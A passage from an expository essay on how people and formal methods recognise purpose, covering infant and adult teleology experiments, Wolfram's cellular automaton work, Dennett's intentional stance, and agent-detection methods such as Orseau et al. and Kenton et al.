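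The large triangle had no purpose of its own. It broke the walls of the house because Heider and Simmel moved a piece of cardboard slightly between exposures, and the students presumably knew this. Heider and Simmel said that they weren't testing whether the descriptions were correct, only how they depended on what was on the screen. The same limit applies to every experiment of this kind. Psychologists can discover how people use the idea of purpose and what prompts them to use it, but a triangle doesn't gain a purpose because 33 out of 34 students agree that it has one, and neither would a planet or a machine.

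The descriptions also depend on the viewer. In 2004 Andrea Heberlein and Ralph Adolphs reported that a patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain described the film in terms of moving shapes, although her eyesight was normal.

### What infants expect

Psychologists measure how long infants look at a film, because infants can't describe what they see. They repeat one event until the infant loses interest, then show a new one. If the infant looks longer at the new event, the psychologists infer that the infant didn't expect it.

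Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used this method with an animation in which a small circle jumped over a column to reach a large circle. They then removed the column. In one test the small circle made the same jump, and in the other it went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen it and the straight path was new. Infants who had first seen the circle jump when the column wasn't in its way showed no such difference. So the first group seems to have expected the circle to take the most efficient route to its goal, rather than just repeat its movements.

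The title refers to Dennett's "intentional stance", in which one predicts a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. But the infants may not have attributed beliefs or desires to the circle. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) distinguishes two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" gives only an end, while "it wanted to be on the other side" gives a state of mind. Csibra and Gergely argue that infants begin with the first kind of explanation and later build the second on it. The first kind requires only the movement, where it leads and what is in the way, all of which the infants could see on the screen.

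It is less clear what makes an infant look for a goal. Several theorists thought that the object had to move by itself, much as the cyberneticists of 1943 had required purposeful behaviour to be active. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, argues that self-propulsion helps but that infants don't need direct evidence of where the movement comes from. Another possible cue is that the object responds to what someone does. Beier and Carey (2013) found that when the object responds to a third party, infants' response to this cue depends on the context.

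None of these cues is a reliable sign of purpose. A thermostat responds when people open or close the windows. A ray of light bends as it passes through a slanted block of glass and goes straight once someone removes the block, so it would also pass the test of taking an efficient route.

### Pointy rocks and hurried scientists

Young children often say that rocks are for something, which adults rarely do. *Functional explanation and the function of explanation* (Lombrozo and Carey, 2006) describes two experiments that the psychologist Deborah Kelemen published in 1999. In one, she asked preschoolers what various things were for, and let them answer that a thing wasn't for anything. They still found functions for all sorts of things. For example, they said that clouds were for raining and lions were for going in the zoo. In the other, children had to say why a rock was pointy. They tended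 to prefer the answer that this kept animals from sitting on it to the answer that bits of stuff had piled up. Adults accepted explanations by purpose only for artefacts and parts of living things.

Frank Keil had found that children were more selective. Second graders in his experiment agreed that plants are green because it is better for the plants and helps there be more of them, but when he asked about emeralds, they preferred an answer about tiny parts. Kelemen objected that "better for" and "helps" are phrases we use about living things, so the wording could have shown the children which answer to choose. The objection seems fair, since those phrases make little sense when applied to emeralds.

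Kelemen thinks that children first learn about purposes from what people do and then extend the idea to everything else. In later work with Cara DiYanni, she found that children were more likely to say that a thing had a purpose if they thought that someone, usually a person or God, had made it. Their mistake may therefore be about where rocks come from, since an adult who believed that somebody had made a rock pointy to keep animals off would also say that this was what the points were for.

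Education may teach people to reject unwarranted explanations by purpose while leaving them inclined to accept them. *The human function compunction* (Kelemen and Rosset, 2009) found that undergraduates who had to answer quickly accepted more statements such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life" than unhurried students did, but made no more mistakes about false physical explanations. *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (Kelemen, Rottman and Seston, 2013) gave the task to 80 physical scientists. They accepted 15 per cent of the unwarranted purpose statements when they had unlimited time, and 29 per cent when they had about three seconds for each. The Psychologist reports that humanities academics showed the same effect and accepted no more of these statements than the scientists did.

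Most of this research took place in countries with a long tradition of belief in a creator. Rottman, Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 105 students in Beijing, who had little belief in gods (*Cultural influences on the teleological stance*, 2017). Under time pressure, the students' acceptance of unwarranted purpose statements rose by 14 percentage points and their errors on the control sentences rose by 6. Overall, they accepted fewer purpose statements than American students had. Religious upbringing may also matter, since secular Jewish children in Israel explain animals by their purposes less often than Orthodox children do. But among the Beijing students, belief in gods had no detectable relation to accepting purpose statements, while those who knew more biology and geology accepted fewer.

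The Chinese results also count against a rival theory, from bethany ojalehto, Sandra Waxman and Douglas Medin, that people like these explanations because the explanations relate things to one another. For example, "Earthworms tunnel underground in order to aerate the soil" connects the worm with its surroundings more than an explanation about seeking moisture does. Other research suggests that Chinese adults think more in terms of relationships than Americans do. If the theory were right, they should have accepted more of these statements than Americans did, but they accepted fewer.

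The evidence that everyone thinks of purpose first is weaker than the evidence that hurried people make this kind of mistake. In Beijing the difference between 14 and 6 points was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), and Rottman and colleagues mention that they failed to replicate the effect in an unpublished attempt. If people have to hold back a natural belief in purposes, those who are good at suppressing automatic responses should accept fewer purpose statements. Rottman and colleagues measured this ability with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring the colour it spells, and found no relationship.

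Hurried people may also misread the sentences. Trees do produce oxygen, and animals can breathe as a result, so someone with a few seconds to judge "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" may check those facts and overlook "so that". A few control sentences could test this. For example, "People chew food in order to strengthen their jaw muscles" wrongly gives a plausible effect of chewing as its purpose. But Rottman and colleagues average these with many sentences of other kinds, so their comparison doesn't show whether hurried people misread them.

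Whichever interpretation is right, we learn nothing about the ozone layer when a chemist agrees in three seconds that it exists to protect the Earth. If we use people's judgments to test a definition, we should prefer those they make when they have time to think.

### Caves, gophers and lemurs

Lombrozo and Carey tested whether people follow Wright's rule that a thing's effect explains why it is there only if the effect helped to bring it about. They gave 36 Harvard undergraduates three short stories each. One was about Sally, who owns a park where tourists picnic in caves and prefer large caves because they echo. It had three versions:

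- Sally enlarges all the caves so that they will produce louder echoes.
- Sally notices that large caves are popular, without realising that the echoes are the reason, and enlarges them all.
- Sally enlarges the caves by accident while making them safer, and the tourists love the echoes.

The students then read the question "Why are Sally's caves large?" and judged several answers, including "Because larger caves produce audible echoes". Across all the stories, they accepted answers of this kind 86 per cent of the time when the maker intended the effect, 50 per cent when the effect mattered but the maker didn't know about it, and 17 per cent when the feature was an accident. The caves end up large and echoing in every version, so the students must have been responding to how the caves got that way.

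Other students read about a cat's large ears or a large satellite dish, and the type of object made no significant difference to whether they accepted an explanation by purpose. This is evidence against the view that people accept such explanations simply because something is alive or man-made. Even though the dish is man-made, the students rarely accepted an explanation of its size by purpose if the engineer had used too much metal by mistake.

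Wright's rule predicts the low figure for accidents. The 50 per cent is more puzzling, because the echoes did help to bring about the large caves by making them popular. Perhaps half the students had missed this. To find out, Lombrozo and Carey gave 32 students similar stories, including one about Fred, a genetic engineer who breeds gophers to eat weeds. Customers prefer gophers with pointy claws, which damage the roots of weeds. Fred doesn't know why these gophers sell, but he decides to give all his gophers pointy claws. Most of the students had understood the story, since they agreed 81 per cent of the time that he probably wouldn't have done so if the claws hadn't had their useful effect. But they accepted the effect as an explanation only 53 per cent of the time.

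Another possibility was that some people require an intention. Another 36 students read either that anthropologists had bred lemurs for large eyes, which are better for catching bugs in dim light, or that natural selection had favoured large eyes. There were similar stories about a fish and a bird. Students accepted the useful effect as an explanation 78 per cent of the time for breeding and 94 per cent for natural selection, a difference that could be due to chance. None thought the animals had got these features by wanting them. This suggests that an intention isn't necessary, although students at selective universities had probably heard evolution explained this way before.

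Lombrozo and Carey suspected that the second version of Sally's story was too unusual, and that people want the process to follow a pattern. They tested this on 72 people. Of those who read only one story about an animal with a popular feature, 58 per cent accepted the explanation. The others first read two other stories in which the same engineer copied whatever sold without knowing why it was useful, and 81 per cent of them accepted it. Repetition alone can't explain the increase, because when 18 people read three stories about useful accidents, only three accepted the explanation.

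Lombrozo and Carey conclude that people accept explanations by purpose when the effect helped bring the thing about and did so through a general process. They suggest this is because explanations help people deal with new cases. If Fred always copies what sells, knowing what customers can use helps to predict his next gopher. Their final experiment modestly supports this. Students who accepted the explanation rated the plausibility of a second story of the same kind at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.5 among the others.

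The need for a pattern might explain why it sounds wrong to say that a leaking hose has the function of knocking out a scientist, since that sort of thing happens only once. But cars deepen ruts in dirt roads all the time, so this requirement wouldn't rule out saying that the rut has a function.

### "Why is it there?" and "What is it for?"

These results support Wright's account as a description of how people explain things. They are also relevant to Neander's view of what biologists mean by "function", though Harvard students' answers are only indirect evidence about biologists. They are less relevant to Millikan's theory, which isn't about what people mean.

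These results also support historical accounts less than they seem to. "Why are Sally's caves large?" is a question about how the caves came to be large, and "because larger caves produce audible echoes" is a causal answer. If Sally enlarged them by accident, that answer is false, and even a philosopher who thought that functions had nothing to do with the past would reject it. Cummins denied that a part's function explains why the part is there, so to test his view we would have to ask what the large caves are *for*. Lombrozo and Carey accept that theories like his can make sense of "hearts are for pumping blood", even if those theories can't explain why there are hearts. People may therefore appeal to history partly because of the question they are asked, since asking why a thing is there means asking about its past.

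It also matters that the answers began with "because" and not "in order to". It would be odd to say that Sally enlarged the caves in order to produce echoes if she didn't know about the echoes.

In 2001, Adee Matan and Susan Carey came closer to asking people what things are for. They told children and adults about objects that one person made for one purpose and another used for something else, such as an object made for watering flowers but used for making tea. Adults and six-year-olds tended to judge what the object was by its maker's intention, but four-year-olds did not do so consistently. Lombrozo and Carey cite this and similar work as evidence that children's idea of function becomes historical around age five. The experiment is better evidence that history affects what people think an object is for. But the history in these stories is somebody's intention, so the results don't show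 what people would say about a heart.

Often people don't know the history. In 2018 Emily Liquin and Lombrozo reported five experiments, with 843 participants, on how people judge explanations such as "kangaroos have long tails for balance". They found that people rely on how well a thing's form fits its supposed function. Participants were more likely to accept even scientifically unwarranted explanations when the fit was good, whether or not they had to hurry. People can judge fit without knowing the history, by looking at the thing as it is now. But a nose and a pair of glasses fit each other well, and someone who knew nothing else about them couldn't tell from the fit which had been shaped to suit the other.

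## Recognising purpose in an unfamiliar object, 2002 to 2025

Archaeologists and astronomers sometimes have to judge whether an object or signal of unknown origin was made for a purpose. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who runs a software company, has returned to this problem several times since 2002. He first looked for a test of the object itself, but by 2016 he had decided that purpose comes from history.

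### When purpose is the simpler description

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram says people can describe any system either by its mechanism or by a purpose, and often choose purpose when it seems simpler. "The marble goes to the bottom of the bowl" is easier to say than a list of every push that gets it there. A system doesn't have to be intelligent to be described this way, since physicists talk in much the same way about things that minimise their energy.

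The simpler description isn't always the more useful one. The atoms in a small molecule tend to settle into the arrangement with the least energy, so a chemist can predict the molecule's shape by looking for that arrangement. But Wolfram notes that for the complicated molecules in living things, knowing how the molecule changes as it forms is usually more helpful.

What seems simple also depends on what people already know. Someone who has learned geometry can describe the digits of π in a few words, as the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. To anyone else they look random, so Wolfram thinks that only people who work within traditional mathematics would see a meaningful purpose in a system that generated them. He is explaining when people talk about purpose. He doesn't claim that having a purpose just means having a simpler description, which would make whether a machine that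 printed π had a purpose depend on who was looking at it. He also says that we can never tell for sure from looking at a system whether anyone created it with a particular purpose in mind.

Evidence from stone tools supports his view. In 2016 Tomos Proffitt and colleagues reported that wild capuchin monkeys in Brazil hammer stones together and knock off sharp flakes that look like early human tools. The monkeys don't use the flakes, but an early human could have struck off one of exactly the same shape to cut meat. According to *Purpose in archeology*, a note to Wolfram's 2002 book, people usually infer an ancient object's purpose from similar-looking objects in use today, which helps little with tools that are 2.6 million years old.

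### The minimality test

People can still make a good guess, and the book suggests a way to do it. Its examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour step by step according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 254, a cell turns black if it or either neighbour is black. Under rule 30, it turns black if its left neighbour is black, or if at least one of itself and its right neighbour is, but not if both conditions hold. Starting from one black cell, the first five rows are:

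```
rule 254         rule 30

    #                #
   ###              ###
  #####            ##..#
 #######          ##.####
#########        ##..#...#
```

The patterns made by rule 254 and rule 30 both grow by one cell on each side at every step. If we guess that the purpose is to make a steadily expanding pattern, rule 254 does only that, while rule 30 also fills the inside with a complicated mixture of black and white that is irrelevant to the purpose. Wolfram finds it much more plausible that somebody set up rule 254 for this purpose. He suggests that we could perhaps recognise a purposeful system by whether it is the minimal one that achieves the purpose.

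The result of the test depends heavily on which purpose we guess. If we guess that the purpose is to produce random-looking numbers, rule 30 is an efficient way to do it, and Wolfram's software has used it for that. If we could guess that a system's purpose is to do exactly what it does, every system would pass. So we have to allow only purposes that are simple to describe, and what is simple depends on what we know.

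"Minimal" could also mean either that a system does nothing extraneous or that its rule is as small as possible. The two meanings differ in the book's next example, automata that double the width of a block of n cells. One version uses six colours and works slowly and in sequence, as a traditional engineer might, taking 2n² + n steps, or 820 for a block of 20 cells. Another uses four colours and takes 3n steps, or 60 for the same block.

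Wolfram then searched the three-colour rules. Each rule specifies a result for 27 combinations of a cell and its neighbours, so there are 3²⁷ possible rules, or about 7.6 trillion. He found 4,277 that worked, roughly one in 1.8 billion. Many of these operate in ways more complex than most familiar artefacts, and some look more like natural systems. The six-colour automaton does little that seems extraneous, but its rule is unnecessarily large. Some of the three-colour automata have much smaller rules but look messy. Someone using the test to decide which kind an engineer had made could therefore choose either.

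Even if we settle what "minimal" means, the test gives both false negatives and false positives. Wolfram points out that engineers hardly ever build minimal systems. On a strict reading, the heart fails because it makes an unnecessary noise, and the thermostat fails because it has a brand name on its case. Wolfram also notes that the correct theory in fundamental physics is often the minimal one that fits the basic observations, although presumably nobody created the laws of physics for a purpose. A marble in a bowl passes too, because a bowl is about as simple a device as one could want for getting a marble to a low point.

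The test also cannot show that a system has failed at its purpose. According to Wolfram, one three-colour rule doubles blocks correctly until n reaches 24. Anyone who had tried it on the first twenty widths would have decided that it was for doubling. The result at 24 would not tell them whether it had gone wrong or had never been for doubling. *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026) describes a similar machine that adds 1 to every number up to 62 and then turns 63 into 72. Wolfram says that a program always just "does what it does" as far as its own rule is concerned. It has a bug only relative to some other specification, such as "n + 1", which we could not find by examining the machine's parts.

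### Gears, pulses and primes

In *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, an essay for the website Edge, Wolfram (2016) returns to the question with the example of a ball rolling down a hill. We can explain its motion by saying that gravity pulls it a little further at each moment, or that its path satisfies the principle of least action. The principle doesn't give the ball an aim, any more than it gives one to a planet. Wolfram asks which explanation is right and considers the minimality test again.

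This time he gives it up because of the computer chip. Nobody would say that a modern processor is the minimal way to do what it does. Many of its features make sense only as a continuation of earlier designs. An ornamented fork raises a similar problem, because the ornament doesn't help anyone eat, although it may have a purpose of its own. Still, people easily see that chips and forks were made for a purpose.

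Wolfram argues that we recognise purpose in an unfamiliar object because we know the history of engineering. His example is the Antikythera mechanism, a corroded lump from an ancient Greek shipwreck. When it broke open and people saw gear wheels, they knew at once that somebody had made it for a purpose. He had already written in the 2002 book, in a passage on its website, Wolfram Science, that artefacts in general are easy to recognise largely because engineers have used the same shapes over and over.

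People recognised from the gears that somebody had made the object, but familiar shapes were not enough to show in detail what it was for, which took most of a century to work out. In 2006 Tony Freeth and colleagues reported that one of the wheels had 223 teeth, and eclipses repeat after 223 lunar months. This is good evidence that the device predicted eclipses, and an alien who had never seen a gear could find it by counting the teeth and watching the moon. So our history of engineering explains the quick recognition better than it explains the slow discovery of purpose, which depended on how the mechanism fitted a task.

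An object can also be obviously artificial without having a purpose. A commenter on *Recognizing intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a rubbish heap. We know that it is unnatural because we know what nature on Earth is like, but aliens who took it for a machine with an unknown purpose would be mistaken.

When we know nothing about the possible makers, simple patterns are poor evidence of purpose. Astronomers announced the first pulsar in 1968, and its regular pulses made people wonder whether it was a beacon, but the source was a spinning neutron star. Earlier in the century, the inventor Nikola Tesla thought strange radio signals were messages from Mars, but Wolfram says they came from natural activity in the upper atmosphere. He then imagines aliens who can move stars and want to show us that they did it on purpose. A straight line or an equilateral triangle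 wouldn't show this, because simple physical processes can produce both. Some asteroids, for example, form a roughly equilateral triangle with Jupiter and the sun.

A more elaborate arrangement would be harder to explain by simple physics, but we might not notice it. Wolfram doubts that we would recognise alien art. Some mobile phone signals resemble the radio noise of the galaxy because engineers designed them to look like noise to keep them from interfering with one another.

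A stream of prime numbers seems to avoid both difficulties, because it is striking and no known star produces one. But Wolfram once built a small cellular automaton that produces primes as something bounces back and forth inside it, and perhaps a physical process could do the same without any civilisation behind it. The example is less convincing because he designed the automaton to make primes. It does show that the mechanism can be small, so we couldn't infer a large and clever cause from the signal alone. Looking inside the source would help, and another page of Wolfram Science concedes that the minimality test needs the mechanism as well as the signal, but the doubling automata show that we might learn little from looking.

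### Three claims about history

From these cases Wolfram concludes that there is no "abstract notion of purpose" and that "purpose is something that comes from history". This runs together three claims:

- People recognise purposes through their knowledge of history.
- History produces purposes.
- Purpose has no abstract definition.

The Antikythera mechanism and the chip are evidence that people recognise purposes from an object's history, at least when they have to judge quickly. To support the claim that history also produces purposes, he turns to people, whose goals plausibly come from their biology and culture, as the woman's taste for milk does. He adds that a machine could think as well as a brain without goals of its own.

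Neither claim shows that purpose has no abstract definition. A woman is a widow because of her history, and we learn that she is one from that history, not by examining her. Yet "a woman whose spouse has died and who has not remarried" is a good abstract definition, and it applies even in countries whose customs we know nothing about. Purpose could be similar. Wright's definition, on which a thing is there because of what it does, refers to history in general terms and could apply to an alien's tools or an alien's heart. So if purposes do come from history, that is a reason to look for a historical definition.

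Wolfram might reply that he means *our* history. He imagines a box containing a trillion human minds in digital form, next to a rock. Electrons do complicated things in both, but he says that what happens in the box derives from the history of our civilisation, while the rock has only a geological history. But if a purpose had to come from our civilisation, an alien's radio beacon would have no purpose, and there would be no point in wondering whether a pulsar was a beacon. Tesla was mistaken about what had produced the signals, but he would have been right if Martians had sent them, whether or not they had anything in common with us.

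The box also differs from the rock in a general way. Much of what happens in the box happens because people chose it for its effects, or because it descends from things that natural selection favoured for their effects. Nothing similar explains the movements of electrons in the rock.

Wolfram also argues against an abstract definition in the essay on the grounds that brains aren't special. According to his Principle of Computational Equivalence, almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple carries out computations as sophisticated as any other's. That would include the weather as well as brains, so he infers that the difference between them must lie in the details of their histories. If the principle is true, purpose can't be defined by computational sophistication, but few of the definitions philosophers have proposed relied on it. A thermostat computes almost nothing, yet it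 is a better candidate for having a goal than a thunderstorm is.

His cases do support the narrower conclusion he had already stated in 2002, that no pattern in an object or a signal proves that somebody made it for a purpose.

### Evolving an automaton for a purpose

In *What's Special about Life?* (November 2025), Wolfram gave automata a purpose and then looked for what they had in common, rather than starting with an object and asking whether it had a purpose.

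He used automata with four colours. A rule assigns one of the four colours to each of the 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of a cell and its two neighbours, so there are 4⁶⁴ possible rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Each automaton started from a single coloured cell and ran for 50 steps. The target was a last row of three equal blocks, coloured red, blue and yellow.

His program began with a rule that did nothing. It repeatedly changed one randomly chosen entry in the rule, ran the automaton again and counted the wrong cells in the last row. It kept the change unless the count had gone up. In his main example, it reached the target exactly after about 4,000 of these mutations. Most attempts failed to reach the target exactly, even after 10,000 mutations.

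Many targets are impossible. The pattern can spread by one cell on each side at each step, so the last row is 101 cells wide, and there are 4¹⁰¹ possible rows, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰. Even if every rule produced a different row, the rules could produce only one row in 2 × 10²². A simple target can also be impossible, or possible but hard to find. In a much smaller experiment with two-colour rules, only 18 of the 128 possible seven-cell rows ever appeared after three steps. Starting from the blank rule, the process reached one of those 18 only about a quarter of the time.

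Rules that he picked at random usually gave patterns that were either very simple or looked random. When the process succeeded or came close, the evolved rules more often gave patterns with repeated motifs and parts that worked somewhat independently, mixed with small patches of disorder. A person could explain at least some of what was going on, such as one stripe stopping another. He calls this "mechanoidal behavior". It also appeared with other targets, such as a particular sequence of colours down the middle column or a triangle that widened at a chosen rate.

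He checked his visual impression by compressing the patterns, since a computer can store a regular pattern in less space than a disorderly one. The evolved patterns fell between the simplest and most complicated patterns that random rules produced. They also tended to become more complicated early in the process, then simpler as the errors disappeared.

His explanation is that most complicated rules have no shortcut, so the only way to find out what they do is to run them, which he calls computational irreducibility. A rule that reliably reaches a simple target has to limit this irreducibility, which it does through regular structures that are easier to follow. The target doesn't matter much, as long as it is simple to describe. The result is interesting for automata, but he judged much of it by eye, and its extension to living cells is still a conjecture.

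### Could the trace reveal a purpose?

The experiment shows what tends to follow when somebody imposes a purpose. To recognise a purpose in an unfamiliar object, we have to reason in reverse, from the trace to the purpose, and that inference is much weaker.

Things evolved for a purpose sometimes show no visible regularity. Wolfram also evolved automata to produce equal numbers of all four colours after 50 steps. A few had an obvious mechanism, but others just happened to reach equality at step 50, with unequal numbers before and after. Changing a single cell usually spoiled the result. When he kept only mutations that also worked after small disturbances, the exact solutions became simple and regular. Most of the automata he evolved to die out after exactly 50 steps also worked for no obvious reason. The regularity therefore seems to come from having to meet a demanding target, or to meet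 a target reliably, rather than from simply having one.

Mechanoidal behaviour can also appear without a purpose. Wolfram says he first identified it while studying the second law of thermodynamics, in automata that nobody had evolved for anything. He thinks it is rare among random rules, but it may still be an unreliable sign of purpose. He doesn't give the relevant rates. If, for example, 90 per cent of adapted systems and 1 per cent of all others showed it, and one in a thousand of the systems we come across were adapted, only about 8 per cent of the systems showing it would be adapted.

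Purpose is hard to recognise in simple objects too. A marble in a bowl and a thermostat both have a visible mechanism and no disorder. A measure of regularity can't separate them when both follow the same equation.

Trained neural networks should be a good test because training adapts them to an objective. But Wolfram wrote in 2026 that, "with overwhelming probability", training does not produce an understandable mechanism. This may be because their objectives are too complicated or their training stops too early, which his theory would allow. He may also be too pessimistic, because in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network used trigonometric identities to do a kind of modular addition. Either way, someone looking for the trace by eye would probably miss it in trained networks, although they are among the clearest modern examples of adaptation.

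The trace appeals to Wolfram because it is roughly the same for every simple purpose, but for that reason even a perfect trace wouldn't show which purpose a system has. Suppose we found his three-block automaton without his notes. We could run it for 30 steps or 80, or watch the middle column instead of the last row. We couldn't learn from the rule that we should stop at step 50 and look across the row. We would need to know that his program had counted errors there.

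Somebody could also pick the same rule by chance from the 3 × 10³⁸ available. It would produce the same pattern, including the trace, but nobody would have selected it for making three blocks. This is the Swampman case without the complication of a mind. If only the evolved copy is for making three blocks, the trace is at best evidence of a purpose, and the purpose itself depends on how the rule was found.

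In the 2025 essay, Wolfram therefore no longer treats the difference between a brain and a random automaton as only a matter of historical detail, as he did in 2016, because a history of adaptation can leave general marks that have nothing to do with our civilisation. In principle, we might recognise an alien organism as a product of adaptation without knowing anything about its planet. Since these marks come from a particular kind of history, they strengthen the claim that purposes come from history.

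The essay is less consistent about whether purpose has a definition. It repeats that any phenomenon can be explained by a purpose, but also says that something counts as a purpose only if an "observer" can decide whether it has been achieved. In biology this needn't be a person, since the environment in effect decides which organisms reproduce. But the essay treats the purpose of evolved automata as the objective of the process that produced them, and says that an arbitrarily chosen rule probably has no simple purpose. This is close to the abstract, historical definition that Wolfram had said could not exist.

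## Purpose as the description that predicts best, 1971 to 2026

If knowing an evolved automaton's purpose helps us predict what it will do, that knowledge will help just as much with an identical automaton that somebody picked at random. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a thing has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as though it had them.

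### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett described three ways to predict a chess-playing computer's moves. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the state of every circuit, which would take far too long. From the design stance, we assume that the computer works as designed and work through its program. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win, look for the best move, and expect the computer to make it. This requires no knowledge of the program, but the prediction will fail if the computer plays badly or is damaged.

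The design stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is for. We expect an alarm clock to ring at seven because that is its function, so using the design stance to define function would be circular. The intentional stance looks more promising, because we can check whether a prediction came true without first deciding what has a purpose.

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett wrote that we can describe a thermostat as believing the room is too cold and wanting it warmer. But the same control unit, connected to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so it is hard to say that its beliefs are about temperature. As a system gets more ways to sense and warm a room, fewer other interpretations fit. Dennett saw no sharp point at which such a system starts to have real beliefs.

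*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) suggests why the thermostat is a borderline case. The rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". A falling stone is better described by physics, since a wish to reach the ground wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola. A neural network that plays the board game go is better described by its goal, because a mechanistic description would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short.

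Critics asked whether such goals were real or only a useful fiction. Dennett had imagined Martians who could predict the motion of every particle on Earth. A human who overheard a woman on the phone to her husband might predict that a car would soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle of wine. The Martians could make the same prediction through a vast calculation, but they would be amazed that the human needed so little information. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than an item-by-item list, even if no one ever finds that description.

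Another objection is that the theory makes purpose depend on an interpreter. An interpreter takes a stance in order to predict something, so we would still have to explain the interpreter's own purposes.

Dennett replied that the pattern doesn't need an actual interpreter. The woman's walk to the shop would be predictable from her wish for milk even if nobody were watching. He thought that interpreters' own purposes were patterns of the same kind. This deals well with the worry that every interpreter needs another interpreter. But he also argued in 1987 that interpreters' purposes derive from natural selection, as a machine's purposes derive from its designers. That makes the theory depend on history, which it had seemed able to do without.

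But "the marble goes to the bottom of the bowl" is also a real pattern by this standard, because it is shorter than a list of the marble's positions. Wolfram also noted that descriptions can be shorter in this way, but he didn't define purpose by it. To do that, we would have to say what the description must be shorter than and what makes it a description of a goal.

### A goal for any behaviour

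Just as every path minimises its distance from itself, every system perfectly achieves some goal that we can write down. Let h be everything that a system has sensed and done so far, and let π(h) be the action it takes next. A utility function is a rule that gives outcomes or actions a score, and we can choose this one:

u(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

Over n steps the system scores n, the highest possible score, and any system that acted differently even once would score less. The system therefore perfectly maximises u, whatever it does.

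Unpredictable systems are just as easy to fit. If a system takes action a with probability π(a | h), we can set u(h, a) = log π(a | h). A common model of imperfect choice makes the probability of an action proportional to e^u, so with this u it reproduces π(a | h) exactly.

A trivial goal can also fit every system. If u is always zero, all actions are equally good, so every system is doing as well as it can. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to work by Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng on inferring goals from behaviour.

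A formal measure therefore has to restrict the goals we can propose. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) mention that we can exclude goals about the system's own actions or penalise complicated goals. The first utility function above fails on both counts because it lists everything the system would do. We can also compare the goal with explanations that don't involve a goal, or change the system's circumstances and see how it responds.

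### Agents and devices, 2018

Orseau and colleagues compared two kinds of hypothesis about the same behaviour. A "device" follows a rule that connects its inputs to its outputs. An "agent" has a utility function and usually takes the best action, but takes some other action with probability ε. They averaged the predictions of all the hypotheses of each kind, giving each one a weight w:

M_d = Σ w_d P(behaviour | device d)

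M_g = Σ w_u P(behaviour | goal u).

If the system was equally likely to be an agent or a device beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The weights stop a hypothesis tailored to fit the data from winning too easily. In an idealised version, a device that takes ℓ bits to describe has a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

They tried this on a triangle in a small maze with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. The devices could respond only to their own last move and whatever was in front of them. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ possible rules, or about 3 × 10¹⁴.

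When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the evidence favored the agent hypotheses by about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the evidence favored the device hypotheses by more than 200 million to 1. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, the evidence still favored the agent hypotheses, by about 98,000 to 1. This clumsy route was better evidence of a goal than the direct one because simple reactions explained it even less well.

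On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to the green one. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that agents keep the same goal throughout, the odds favored the device hypotheses by about a trillion to 1. When they let agents change goals occasionally, the odds for the same path favored the agent hypotheses by about 700 trillion to 1.

They also chose the triangle's moves themselves. Like the cardboard triangle in Heider and Simmel's film, it had no goals of its own, so the verdict "agent" could at best be true of whoever moved it.

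The comparison also depends on whether the planning procedure counts toward a hypothesis's length. "Reach the magenta balloon" is a short goal, but it predicts the triangle's moves only when combined with a procedure for finding the best route. If a device's program is allowed to include the same procedure, the device can imitate any agent. If writing out the procedure takes c bits, the odds in favor of the agent hypotheses can never exceed about 2^c to 1, however long we watch.

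Orseau and colleagues considered another system of weights, which also penalizes computing time. It penalizes devices, but not agents, for the time planning takes, so "everything may look like an agent". They suggested compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's goals. That might give sensible results, but nothing about purpose justifies doubling the penalty rather than tripling it.

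### Changing what an action does, 2022

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues objected that this method depends only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any agent could, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. They proposed that agents are systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently.

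Their example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It can set off to the left or the right, but a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it sets off to the left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose that the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times out of four. These chances swap over, and a mouse that is after the cheese will learn to set off to the left. Kenton and colleagues require the mouse to be "aware" of the change, but this need only mean that it has enough trials to learn from.

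Further experiments can reveal what the mouse is after. If we change the setup so that where the mouse ends up no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it should stop adjusting to the ice. That would show that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned experiments like these into an algorithm and proved that, under five assumptions, the algorithm correctly identifies every decision and the goal behind it.

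The woman passes this test, because she would walk the other way if she knew that the shop had moved. The marble fails, because it would still roll downhill even if a motor moved the bowl so that the bottom got further away whenever it did. This test improves on the feedback definitions, most of which couldn't exclude the marble without also excluding something that does have a goal.

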